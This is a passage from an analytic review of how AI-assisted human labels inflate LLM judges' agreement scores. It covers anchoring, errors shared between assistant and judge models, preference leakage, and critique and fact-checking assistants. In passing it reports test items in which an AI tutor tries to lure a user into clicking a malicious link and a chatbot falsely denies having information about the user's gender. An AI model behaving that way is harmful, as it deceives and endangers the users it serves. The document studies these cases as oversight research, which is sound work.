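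| | Raters work alone | Raters copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 76% |
| A majority of five raters is right | 94% | 86% |
| The model agrees with the majority | 77% | 93% |

The raters agree with each other more, though each is as accurate as before. The majority label has become less accurate, because a vote among five people corrects scattered mistakes but not shared ones. The model's score has risen from slightly below its true accuracy to well above it. Anyone who looked only at the agreement figures would conclude that both the labels and the model had improved.

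Beck and colleagues point out that earlier studies reporting high-quality labels from pre-filled suggestions often measured quality by agreement between raters. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers can rely on such agreement only if they are confident that the model interprets the categories more correctly than people do, which is hard to establish for a subjective task.

Raters can also come to agree for better reasons than copying the judge. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, two experts judged whether a cited sentence supported each of 51 statements that models had extracted from research papers. They agreed on 55% at first and on 92% after receiving a written rubric. The researchers withheld the AI judge's verdicts in both rounds, so copying can't explain the rise. The rubric brought the experts' standards closer together, but the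 researchers, not the AI judge, set that standard, and readers can inspect it.

Assistance may also increase agreement on one part of a task but not another. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) describes a pilot in which 18 people marked events in videos and labelled them, for example as "normal" or "abnormal". A model's pre-filled annotations made them more consistent with each other, mainly by giving them a shared starting point for when events began and ended. The variety of their labels changed only slightly. The pilot was small, and the suggestions may still have influenced the labels in subtler ways.

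### Whether raters were corrected or swayed

Defenders of assisted labels can reply that the suggestions helped raters correct their mistakes. On this view, the unaided labels were poor, and GPT-4's score of 0.47 was the misleading one.

A worker who has to consider 20 labels for every quote will easily forget one, and a list of suggestions is a useful reminder. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for example, studied labels for speakers' attributes in several languages. Its annotators, working through more than 10,000 items, failed to apply the label "vegetarian" to an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and a model caught the omission.

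Agreement among unaided raters doesn't prove they are right, either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared human and model coding of the same material without knowing which was which, and preferred the human coding 51.5% of the time, a statistical tie. For several categories, the human coders agreed with each other but the expert preferred the model's coding.

A result from Schroeder and colleagues also fits this reply. Llama's F1 against GPT-4's labels was 0.62, well above either model's F1 against the unaided raters' labels. If the unaided labels were correct and the two models made unrelated mistakes, the models should have agreed much less. So either the raters missed many labels that both models found, or both models misread the themes in the same way.

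Still, correction would have to explain a large difference. Unaided majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, and assisted majorities chose at least 81%. If correction explains the whole difference, unaided majorities wrongly omitted at least 41% of GPT-4's suggestions. Some of those omissions were surely mistakes, but others may have occurred because GPT-4 applied themes more broadly than the raters did, a possibility that Schroeder and colleagues raise for "Health Education & Support".

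Agreement figures alone can't settle the matter. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels made by people and models together, keeps both explanations open when the two agree, and uses its estimate of each to decide whether another review is worthwhile. To separate correction from sway, researchers need three things:

- labels for the same items with and without the suggestions
- a trustworthy answer for each item, from someone who saw no model's output
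- separate results for the items where the suggestion was right and where it was wrong.

Raters who are merely corrected by a suggestion will do better where it is right and no worse where it is wrong, but raters who are swayed will do worse where it is wrong. Checking this requires independent answers. Shi and colleagues had them, and their raters' lower accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong looks like sway, though the groups may not have been comparable. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answers. The community workers who wrote the New York codebook would be well placed to supply them, provided they hadn't seen GPT-4's labels.

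Another approach is to plant wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew the correct answers. Workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. Workers with favourable views of AI let more errors through. Workers also rejected fewer suggestions, right and wrong alike, when they had to type in the correct value for each one they rejected.

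These results suggest that human reviewers are good at catching slips but bad at catching conceptual errors. This is a problem for judge validation, because a judge's misunderstanding of a category is a conceptual error. But the experiment had no unaided group, so we can't tell how much the suggestions contributed to the workers' errors. A worker who doesn't know the rule may well get the figure wrong without a suggestion. In one case the suggestion was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Anchoring can't explain that result, since it would have made them more likely to accept the suggestion.

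For subjective tasks, where planting a "wrong" suggestion makes less sense, researchers could use the blind comparison from *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Wherever the unaided and assisted labels differ, an expert would choose the better one without knowing which was which. If the expert usually preferred the assisted label, the case that the judge's verdict corrected raters' mistakes would be much stronger.

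An easier test, also possible with Schroeder and colleagues' data, is to score GPT-4 against the labels that raters made with Llama's help. A score far below 0.79 would suggest that much of GPT-4's gain came from raters adopting its particular suggestions. A similar score would be harder to interpret, because raters could have adopted mistakes that both models make.

### Experts and newer models

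Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence, and call for follow-up studies with experts. Two studies from 2026 offer some evidence, and both found little effect on agreement.

*Digital Registrar* describes a system that extracts structured data from cancer pathology reports. Two pathologists edited drafts from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for 893 reports. To test for anchoring, they also labelled 196 of the reports without the drafts. Kappa averaged 0.015 higher with the drafts, and the median difference was zero. Of 93 comparisons across annotators, organs and fields, 72 showed no change.

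This is encouraging for tasks of that kind, but there are reasons not to generalise from it. The pathologists were co-authors who knew the purpose of the test, and they labelled the same reports in both conditions, so they may have remembered some answers. Much of the work was extracting facts already stated in the reports, which leaves less room for a suggestion to shift a rater's interpretation. The two pathologists also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.844 when they used the drafts.

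The kappas also indicate the model's score only indirectly. The study reports that the model was about 92% accurate, measured against the draft-assisted labels. A more useful test would score the model on the 196 reports twice, once against each set of labels, to see whether its accuracy is lower against the labels the pathologists made without its drafts.

In *SciPaths* (2026), expert annotators identified the earlier work that a scientific discovery depended on. Two worked without a model, while the others wrote their own draft and then consulted one. Agreement was similar whether or not the annotators in a pair had used a model, at 69% to 78% for one part of the task and 87% to 93% for the other. Experts may resist suggestions, but the study's design could also explain the result. The annotators who used models had committed to an answer before seeing any output, and they used different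 models, so they had no single set of suggestions to converge on.

Neither study measured how much a judge's score rises when experts see its verdicts, and the experiments that measured a model's score used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much more accurate, so raters have fewer errors to copy. But raters also have more reason to trust them, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

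## Errors shared by an assistant and a different judge

To avoid showing raters the judge's own verdicts, a team may use one company's model as the assistant and another's as the judge. But if both models make the same mistake and raters copy it from the assistant, the judge will still be marked correct.

Assistance can therefore raise scores in two ways. Part of the gain appears only when the tool that helped the raters is also the judge. The rest appears with any judge that makes similar errors. A 2016 experiment on grammar measured both parts.

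### Two parsers and three sets of labels

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied the labels used to test parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. For each word, an annotator records its part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun that depends on "need" as its object. A parser's labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which it gets both the head and the relation right. To save time, many projects have people correct a parser's output instead of labelling from scratch.

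Berzak and colleagues took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and produced three reference sets:

- One person labelled each sentence from scratch and another corrected the result.
- A third person corrected the output of a parser called Turbo.
- A fourth person corrected the output of a parser called RBG.

Five MIT students took these roles at random for each sentence. All had trained for two months and practiced for several more. Students correcting a draft did not know whether a person or a program had written it.

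| Reference set | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a person | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers scored almost the same on labels that a person had started. On average, each parser scored 6.3 points higher than this on labels corrected from its own output, and 2.5 points higher on labels corrected from the other parser's output. Using a different parser as the assistant therefore removed about three-fifths of the gain.

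The tool-specific part was large enough to make one of two equally good parsers look clearly better. Turbo led by 4.3 points on the labels it had helped to make, and RBG led by 3.5 points on the labels RBG had helped to make. The shared part is harder to notice because it raises both scores without creating a gap between them.

### Were the shared gains mistakes?

A parser could also score higher against labels made by correcting its rival's output because those labels are more accurate. This would happen if both parsers were right about a word and the person working from scratch was wrong. To test for this, Berzak and colleagues had the remaining student rank the competing labels for each sentence without knowing where they came from.

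Overall, the students preferred the human-started label in 57% to 64% of disagreements. The results were very different when Berzak and colleagues separated outputs that only one parser produced from those that both produced. The table shows how often the ranking student preferred the human-started label when a reviewer had approved a parser's output that differed from it.

| Output the reviewer approved | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
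|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo's alone | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| RBG's alone | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Shared by both parsers | 52% | 58% | 52% |

Reviewers who approved output from only one parser had usually accepted a mistake. Outputs shared by both parsers were not clearly worse than the human-started labels, and only the preference on heads, at 58%, was statistically significant. Shared outputs were also more common, with 415 approved relations against 217 from one parser alone.

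Berzak and colleagues concluded that annotators could safely review the outputs on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. That seems reasonable for building a dataset, but it is riskier for testing a parser. A preference close to 50% could mean that the shared output was right about half the time. Labels corrected from a parser would then give both parsers undeserved credit for the other half, while human-started labels would wrongly penalise them for the half they got right. The parsers' true accuracy would lie somewhere between the two scores. (The near-tie could also mean that many words had two acceptable analyses.)

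### The Penn Treebank precedent

Correcting a program's output goes back to the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with grammatical labels. In 1993, its creators compared two ways of labelling parts of speech. Berzak and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected an automatic tagger's output. The creators concluded that correction was faster, more consistent and more accurate, and projects in German, French and Arabic adopted the method.

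The rise in agreement could have come from better labels or from a shared starting point. The 1993 study also found that the corrected labels were closer to an independent annotation than the unaided ones were, which supports the first explanation. Berzak and colleagues found that corrected labels were worse than unaided ones, but a second person had reviewed their unaided labels. Both results may be right, since correcting a tagger's output could produce better labels than one person's first attempt but worse ones than two people working carefully.

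The Treebank then became the standard test for taggers. When Berzak and colleagues had people label 300 of its test sentences from scratch in two versions, each with separate reviewers, the versions matched on 95.65% of part-of-speech tags. Taggers had been scoring above 97% against the Treebank's own labels for more than a decade. They probably scored higher partly because they had learned the Treebank's conventions from their training data, but it may also have helped that the Treebank's labels began as a tagger's output.

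### How a copied error helps a second judge

The size of the shared gain depends on how strongly raters follow the assistant into error and how far the judge's errors overlap with the assistant's. If the judge and the raters have no other reason to err on the same items, the relationship is simple:

excess joint error of judge and labels = *s* × excess joint error of judge and assistant

Here *s* is the raters' error rate on items the assistant gets wrong, minus their error rate on items it gets right. If raters ignore the assistant, *s* is 0 and the assistant's errors don't affect the labels. If they copy all of its answers, *s* is 1.

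In the earlier example, raters assisted by judge A were wrong on 60% of the items that A got wrong and 5% of those it got right, so *s* was 0.55. Judge B, whose errors were independent of A's, agreed with the raters' labels 77.2% of the time.

Suppose instead that 8 of B's 10 errors per 100 items fall on items that A also gets wrong, so the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Chance alone would put 2 of B's errors on those items, so the excess joint error of A and B is 0.06. Multiplying this by 0.55 gives an excess joint error of 0.033 for B and the labels. Doubling that gives a 6.6-point rise in agreement, which brings B's score to 83.8%.

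That is still below B's true accuracy of 90%, but it is above the 77.2% that an equally accurate judge would score if it didn't share A's errors. A team that used these labels to choose between the two would pick B, even though both are equally accurate.

### How often current models err together

Recent studies have found correlations of about this size. For example, Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models.

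Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task close to checking citations. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored them on 1,000 items against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

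effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using different families made little difference. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs all crossed family lines. The closest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. (The panel contained only two same-family pairs, so the comparison is rough.)

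How difficult the items were for people explained little of the overlap in the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that differ from the majority's, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

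When there are three or more possible labels, a judge gains from a mistake the human copied from the assistant only if the judge gives the same wrong label. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

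Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 points on HELM and 7 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the company, because a difference of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with a difference of more than 5 points in how often the models matched. Different company names also did not guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

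### Questions the judge can't answer

Models that fail on the same questions are also likely to misjudge the same answers. *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), tested this on finance, maths and reasoning questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the questions and graded the responses to them. They could use outside resources but not chatbots, so their labels were not AI-assisted.

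In one version of the test, a judge saw one correct response and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. The kappa between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the experts was 0.78 on questions GPT-4o could answer itself and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer first, kappa on the questions it couldn't answer fell further, to 0.16.

This suggests that a judge built on a different model could still share the assistant's errors on hard items. Suppose the assistant can't answer a question and tells the rater that a wrong response is correct. A judge from another company may well be unable to answer it either, and may accept the same response. The team would then see agreement on the kind of item where it most needed an independent check.

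Giving a judge a correct reference answer restored most of the lost agreement. When GPT-4o received an expert-written answer, its kappa on the questions it couldn't answer rose to 0.83. Correct answers written by a model also helped. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges averaged a kappa of 0.61 when given its expert-verified answers and 0.69 when given human-written ones.

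Incorrect reference answers, however, reduced the judges' average kappa on those questions from 0.46 to 0.21. If the assistant writes a reference answer that both the rater and the judge consult, one mistake in it can therefore mislead both, even if the judge would have been right without it. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for a popular benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

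### Why different models make the same mistakes

Shared training data is an obvious cause. Turbo and RBG used different algorithms but learned from the same labelled sentences, so any gaps or oddities in those sentences could have affected both. Language models from different companies probably share much of their training text, but developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to measure the overlap.

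Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, creates a more direct link. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini 1.5's. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies' responses, and each tended to favour the copy trained on its own answers.

Li and colleagues measured this with a score that compares a copy's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both judges. The score was 23.6%, which is about what one would get if each copy won 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other judge. They then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that had written the training data:

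| Relationship between judge and data-writing model | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data-writing model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company, close relative | 8.9% |
| Same company, more distant relative | 2.8% |

Li and colleagues found that a model that had learned from the judge passed on the judge's preferences almost as strongly as the judge did, even though it came from a different developer. The effect was much weaker between two distantly related models from the same company. A model's training history may therefore matter more than its developer, but they ran these comparisons on only one pair of teacher models.

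The judges' preference for their own student models seemed to depend largely on style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic habits but keep the meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so a judge can have this preference without being able to identify its source.

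When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 as teachers, the score was close to zero. The score measures only differences between two judges, so this could mean either that neither favoured its own student or that both had the same preferences. Shared preferences would be a problem for a team that wants its assistant and judge to make different errors.

Judges may favour models similar to themselves even without a known family link. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from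 Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

An assistant and a judge that share such preferences will overrate the same responses. If the assistant leads raters to overrate them too, the labels will confirm the judge's mistake. The risk is greatest when the evaluated responses come from models that resemble both the assistant and the judge. Teams therefore need to consider where the responses came from, as well as which models assisted and judged.

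### What a change of model family buys

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared the errors of pairs of models within and across families. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements. They inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe, so the results may not carry over exactly to written verdicts. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With another, it was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them.

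But the share of false statements that both models accepted barely changed. It went from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them with one probe, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Gorbett and colleagues explain this by splitting the share into chance overlap, which depends only on the two models' error rates, and excess joint error. A model from another family may make less similar errors but more of them, in which case the total can stay the same or rise.

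The excess over chance matters more for validating a judge, because some overlap would occur by chance even with independent labels. Gorbett and colleagues ran a comparison using only families with several models, which made the average error rates similar. In that comparison, changing family reduced the excess from 4.9% to 3.8% of false statements with one probe, a 22% reduction, and from 4.6% to 4.3% with the other, a 7% reduction.

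Using any model other than the assistant as the judge should help much more than choosing one from a different family instead of a sibling. If the judge and the assistant are equally accurate, the formula for copied errors implies that the judge's gain is the gain the assistant would have had as the judge, multiplied by the correlation between their errors. Correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 would leave the judge with roughly half of the assistant's gain. Berzak's parsers kept about two-fifths. Choosing a different family would lower the correlation by a further 0.05 to 0.1, going by Kohli's results and those of Gorbett and colleagues.

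These figures are rough, partly because most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so correlations may be higher now. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes overall. Two models that are each 80% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.4, have an excess joint error of 6.4% of items. If both reached 95% accuracy and their correlation rose to 0.6, the excess would fall to 2.9%. The problem should therefore shrink on tasks that models now do well and persist on those where they still make many mistakes.

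Model family is also a poor predictor of how much any particular pair's errors overlap. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, while the average difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was less than one percentage point. Teams with even a modest set of trustworthy labels made without AI help would learn more by measuring how much their assistant's and judge's errors overlap than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

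## What critiques and fact-checking tools do to raters' errors

The main argument for helping raters is that their unaided labels can be poor. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right about 75.1% of sentences, while the fact-checking model was right about 87.7%. If the raters' errors had been independent of the model's, the two would have agreed on only about 69% of sentences, almost 19 points below the model's true accuracy. Raising the model's accuracy from 87.7% to 95% would then raise its agreement with these raters by less than 4 points.

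Help that lets raters correct their own mistakes should therefore make their labels better for validating judges. But as the example of judges A and B showed, more accurate labels can still favour a weaker judge that shares their errors.

### Early experiments with critiques

Researchers at OpenAI ran two influential early experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text. One critique was that a summary placing a story in a medieval kingdom should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries written by models, by people, and by people trying to mislead the reader. Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws overall and found the deliberate flaws 50% more often.

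Most of the flaws that assisted labellers reported came from the model. They took about as many from it as unaided labellers found in total, so they must have found only about half as many on their own as unaided labellers did. The model had probably already listed the obvious flaws, but people may also search less once they have a list. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models can detect some flaws that they leave out of their critiques, and a labeller who treated the list as complete would miss those.

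In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they had trained to point out problems in code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code written by ChatGPT, spending about 50 minutes on each piece. Some started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They also raised fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone.

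CriticGPT also examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. It also doesn't establish whether the lower ratings were correct, since a reviewer may have spotted a real error with the critic's help or believed a false complaint.

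Both experiments measured how well people found problems, not whether the final labels were right. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels might harm models trained on them. Consistent errors also make labels a poor test of a judge.

Later researchers looked for such errors using questions with known answers. The most relevant results come from Jain and colleagues; Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*; and Shi and colleagues. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three projects, so they aren't independent replications of one another.

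### Accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong

Assistance can raise raters' average accuracy while reducing how many of the assistant's mistakes they catch, and the average alone doesn't show this loss. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 items. Raters working alone correctly label 64 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that the assistant gets wrong, for a total of 74. With the assistant's help, they correctly label 76 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20, for a total of 80.

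All three studies therefore report raters' accuracy separately for items the assistant got right and items it got wrong. Good assistance should raise accuracy on the first group without lowering it on the second. If raters do worse with the assistant than without it on the items it got wrong, they are over-relying on it.

The gap between the two figures equals *s*, which determines how much of the assistant's error passes into the labels. In the example, the gap is 30 points without help (80% versus 50%) and 75 points with it (95% versus 20%). Some gap exists even when raters work alone, because people and models find some of the same items hard. The gap can also widen without over-reliance if raters improve only on the items the assistant gets right.

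### Nine versions of a fact-checking assistant

Jain and colleagues built their assistant by fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. To check a sentence, it split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web and quoted its sources. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, one quotation gave the vitamin C in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg) and another gave an adult's daily requirement (40 mg). The assistant then explained how the evidence bore on each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of repeated runs that reached the same verdict.

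The main experiment used 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. A team would most want people to check these sentences, since the assistant was right on only 60.5% of them. Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. "Evidence" in the table means word-for-word quotations with links, which always appeared with the search results.

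| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
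| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

Raters who saw the verdict together with the reasoning gained the most accuracy when the assistant was right and lost the most when it was wrong. The published figures imply that the group shown evidence, reasoning and verdict was right on about 45% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong, about 16 points worse than people working alone. The interface warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading, but neither these warnings nor a displayed confidence of around 60% or less prevented the loss.

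Evidence by itself was the only form of help that improved accuracy where the assistant was right without reducing it where the assistant was wrong. One likely reason is that raters could judge the quotations for themselves. The quotations could also be useful when the assistant's verdict was wrong, because it might have found the right page but misread it.

The finding that verdicts and reasoning cause harm (p < 0.001) is more secure than the finding that evidence helps. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which is weaker support given that Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help. Evidence alone also did not significantly outperform evidence, reasoning and verdict together on overall accuracy. Showing the verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, may also do harm, even though neither produced a clear change. Groups that saw these scored somewhat lower than unaided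 raters on the assistant's errors, and at least one of the differences came close to significance.

In the last condition, raters saw two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the assistant had the right answer. Raters had about twice as much text to read as in the next-longest condition, which may have led many to ignore it. The assistant also wasn't trained to argue both sides, and a better-designed debate might work better.

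Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right. With the bonus on offer, unaided raters' accuracy on sentences that the assistant got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters offered the same bonus who saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning still did much worse on those sentences than the unaided raters.

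### Practised raters gained nothing

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice checking facts. The raters' unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing them evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. Showing them the fullest version of the output, with verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

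Evidence may have helped novices mainly by replacing a step they had not yet learned to do well, such as finding a good source. Some of the "unaided" raters had probably taken part in earlier assisted rounds, since the researchers let people join more than one experiment. They could have picked up search habits from the assistant, which would make the later comparison understate the assistant's contribution.

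One of the study's most favourable results came from a follow-up between the two rounds, in which majority votes by raters who saw evidence were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, compared with 71.3% for unaided majorities in the first round. But the follow-up was open to everyone who had already taken part, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the gain.

This suggests that how much assistance helps depends on who the raters are. A tool that improves the labels of new crowd workers may not improve those of experienced assessors, or may make them worse.

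### Whether the gold labels were independent

These figures all depend on the gold labels, which are the standard for judging whether the assistant and the raters were right. Jain and colleagues got the labels from a separate pool of people specifically trained in fact verification. Three people from this pool rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold label. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate.

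A different pool of people wrote the assistant's training examples, so the assistant did not learn from the gold raters' judgements. The paper doesn't say whether the gold raters used AI tools. If they did, the gold labels could share errors with the assistant, which would make its 87.7% too high.

Ordinary mistakes in the gold labels would have a different effect. If a gold label is wrong and the assistant is right, the study counts the assistant's answer as an error, and a rater who sensibly follows it appears over-reliant. The study counted the assistant as wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so even 10 bad labels among them would noticeably exaggerate the harm. Some bad labels are plausible because these were hard sentences on which trained people could also make mistakes. But bad labels are unlikely to explain all of the harm. Good quotations should also have led raters to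 the true answer on mislabelled sentences, and so to be marked wrong, yet raters who saw only evidence did not appear to do worse on the sentences where the assistant was counted as wrong.

### Two suggestions from GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues tested assistance on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, difficult science questions and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They focused on 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. When crowd workers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%.

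The improvement was much larger on the 46 questions that GPT-5-mini got right when it answered alone, where raters went from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, they went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but it isn't over-reliance in the stricter sense, because raters did no worse with the suggestions than without them, even on the questions the model got wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the change on those questions ran from −2.2 to +12.7 points, which makes a drop like the one in Jain's experiment very unlikely.

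There are several possible reasons why Xu and colleagues found no such drop. Unaided raters were right on fewer than a fifth of the questions that the model got wrong, so they had few correct answers to give up, whereas Jain's raters had been right on 61.5%. The second suggestion could also be correct when the model's main answer was wrong. Finally, the comparison group wasn't strictly unaided. Participants could consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of their answers may already have contained a model's mistakes.

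Wrong suggestions seem to have misled raters on some questions. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong, and most unaided raters were right but most assisted raters were wrong. Some of these questions called for a sense of humour or cultural knowledge, and others for tedious step-by-step work that a suggestion let raters skip. With so few raters per question, chance may account for some of the 15.

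Assistance can also cause errors without suggesting a wrong answer. In another version of the experiment, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, left the uncertain ones to people, and combined the results. For a transcript in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The combined answers were wrong on every deception question in the test set. A judge that used a similar breakdown could easily miss the same thing.

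### Larger losses in safety-related tasks

In the study by Shi and colleagues, committee accuracy on questions the models got wrong was 14 to 16 points lower with assistance. On questions the models got right, it was 7.3 points higher with Sonnet's candidate answers and 11.5 points higher with Gemini's pre-filled subtasks. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. Individual raters showed the same pattern, so committee voting did not cause it.

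Offering several answers did little to make people more critical. Shi and colleagues put Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hid its ranking and confidence. Even so, when the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging whether messages were deceptive, and 16% of the time when choosing between two chatbot replies.

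The wording of the explanations may have revealed which answer the model preferred. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters correctly called the second message deceptive. In its explanation for "not deceptive", Sonnet flatly called the message truthful, but it began its explanation for "deceptive" with "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive".

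Gemini's subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but often no such parts remained. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. In another example, raters had to choose between two replies about music and hormones, one of which ended by asking about a film the user had seen. Gemini's pre-filled answers were that the film was irrelevant and the other reply was better. All three assisted raters agreed, but all three unaided raters and the person in the original conversation preferred the reply with the film. Neither group of raters could see the earlier conversation, which may have explained the reference to the film.

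Some errors that raters make with assistance aren't copied from the model. The answer to one question was a Danish film director whose birth year was related in a certain way to those of two other people. Gemini found the right name by itself, but its subtasks gave raters only fragments of the reasoning. Three raters built on different fragments, and each named a different wrong director. Errors like these make the labels less accurate, but they don't favour a judge that resembles the assistant.

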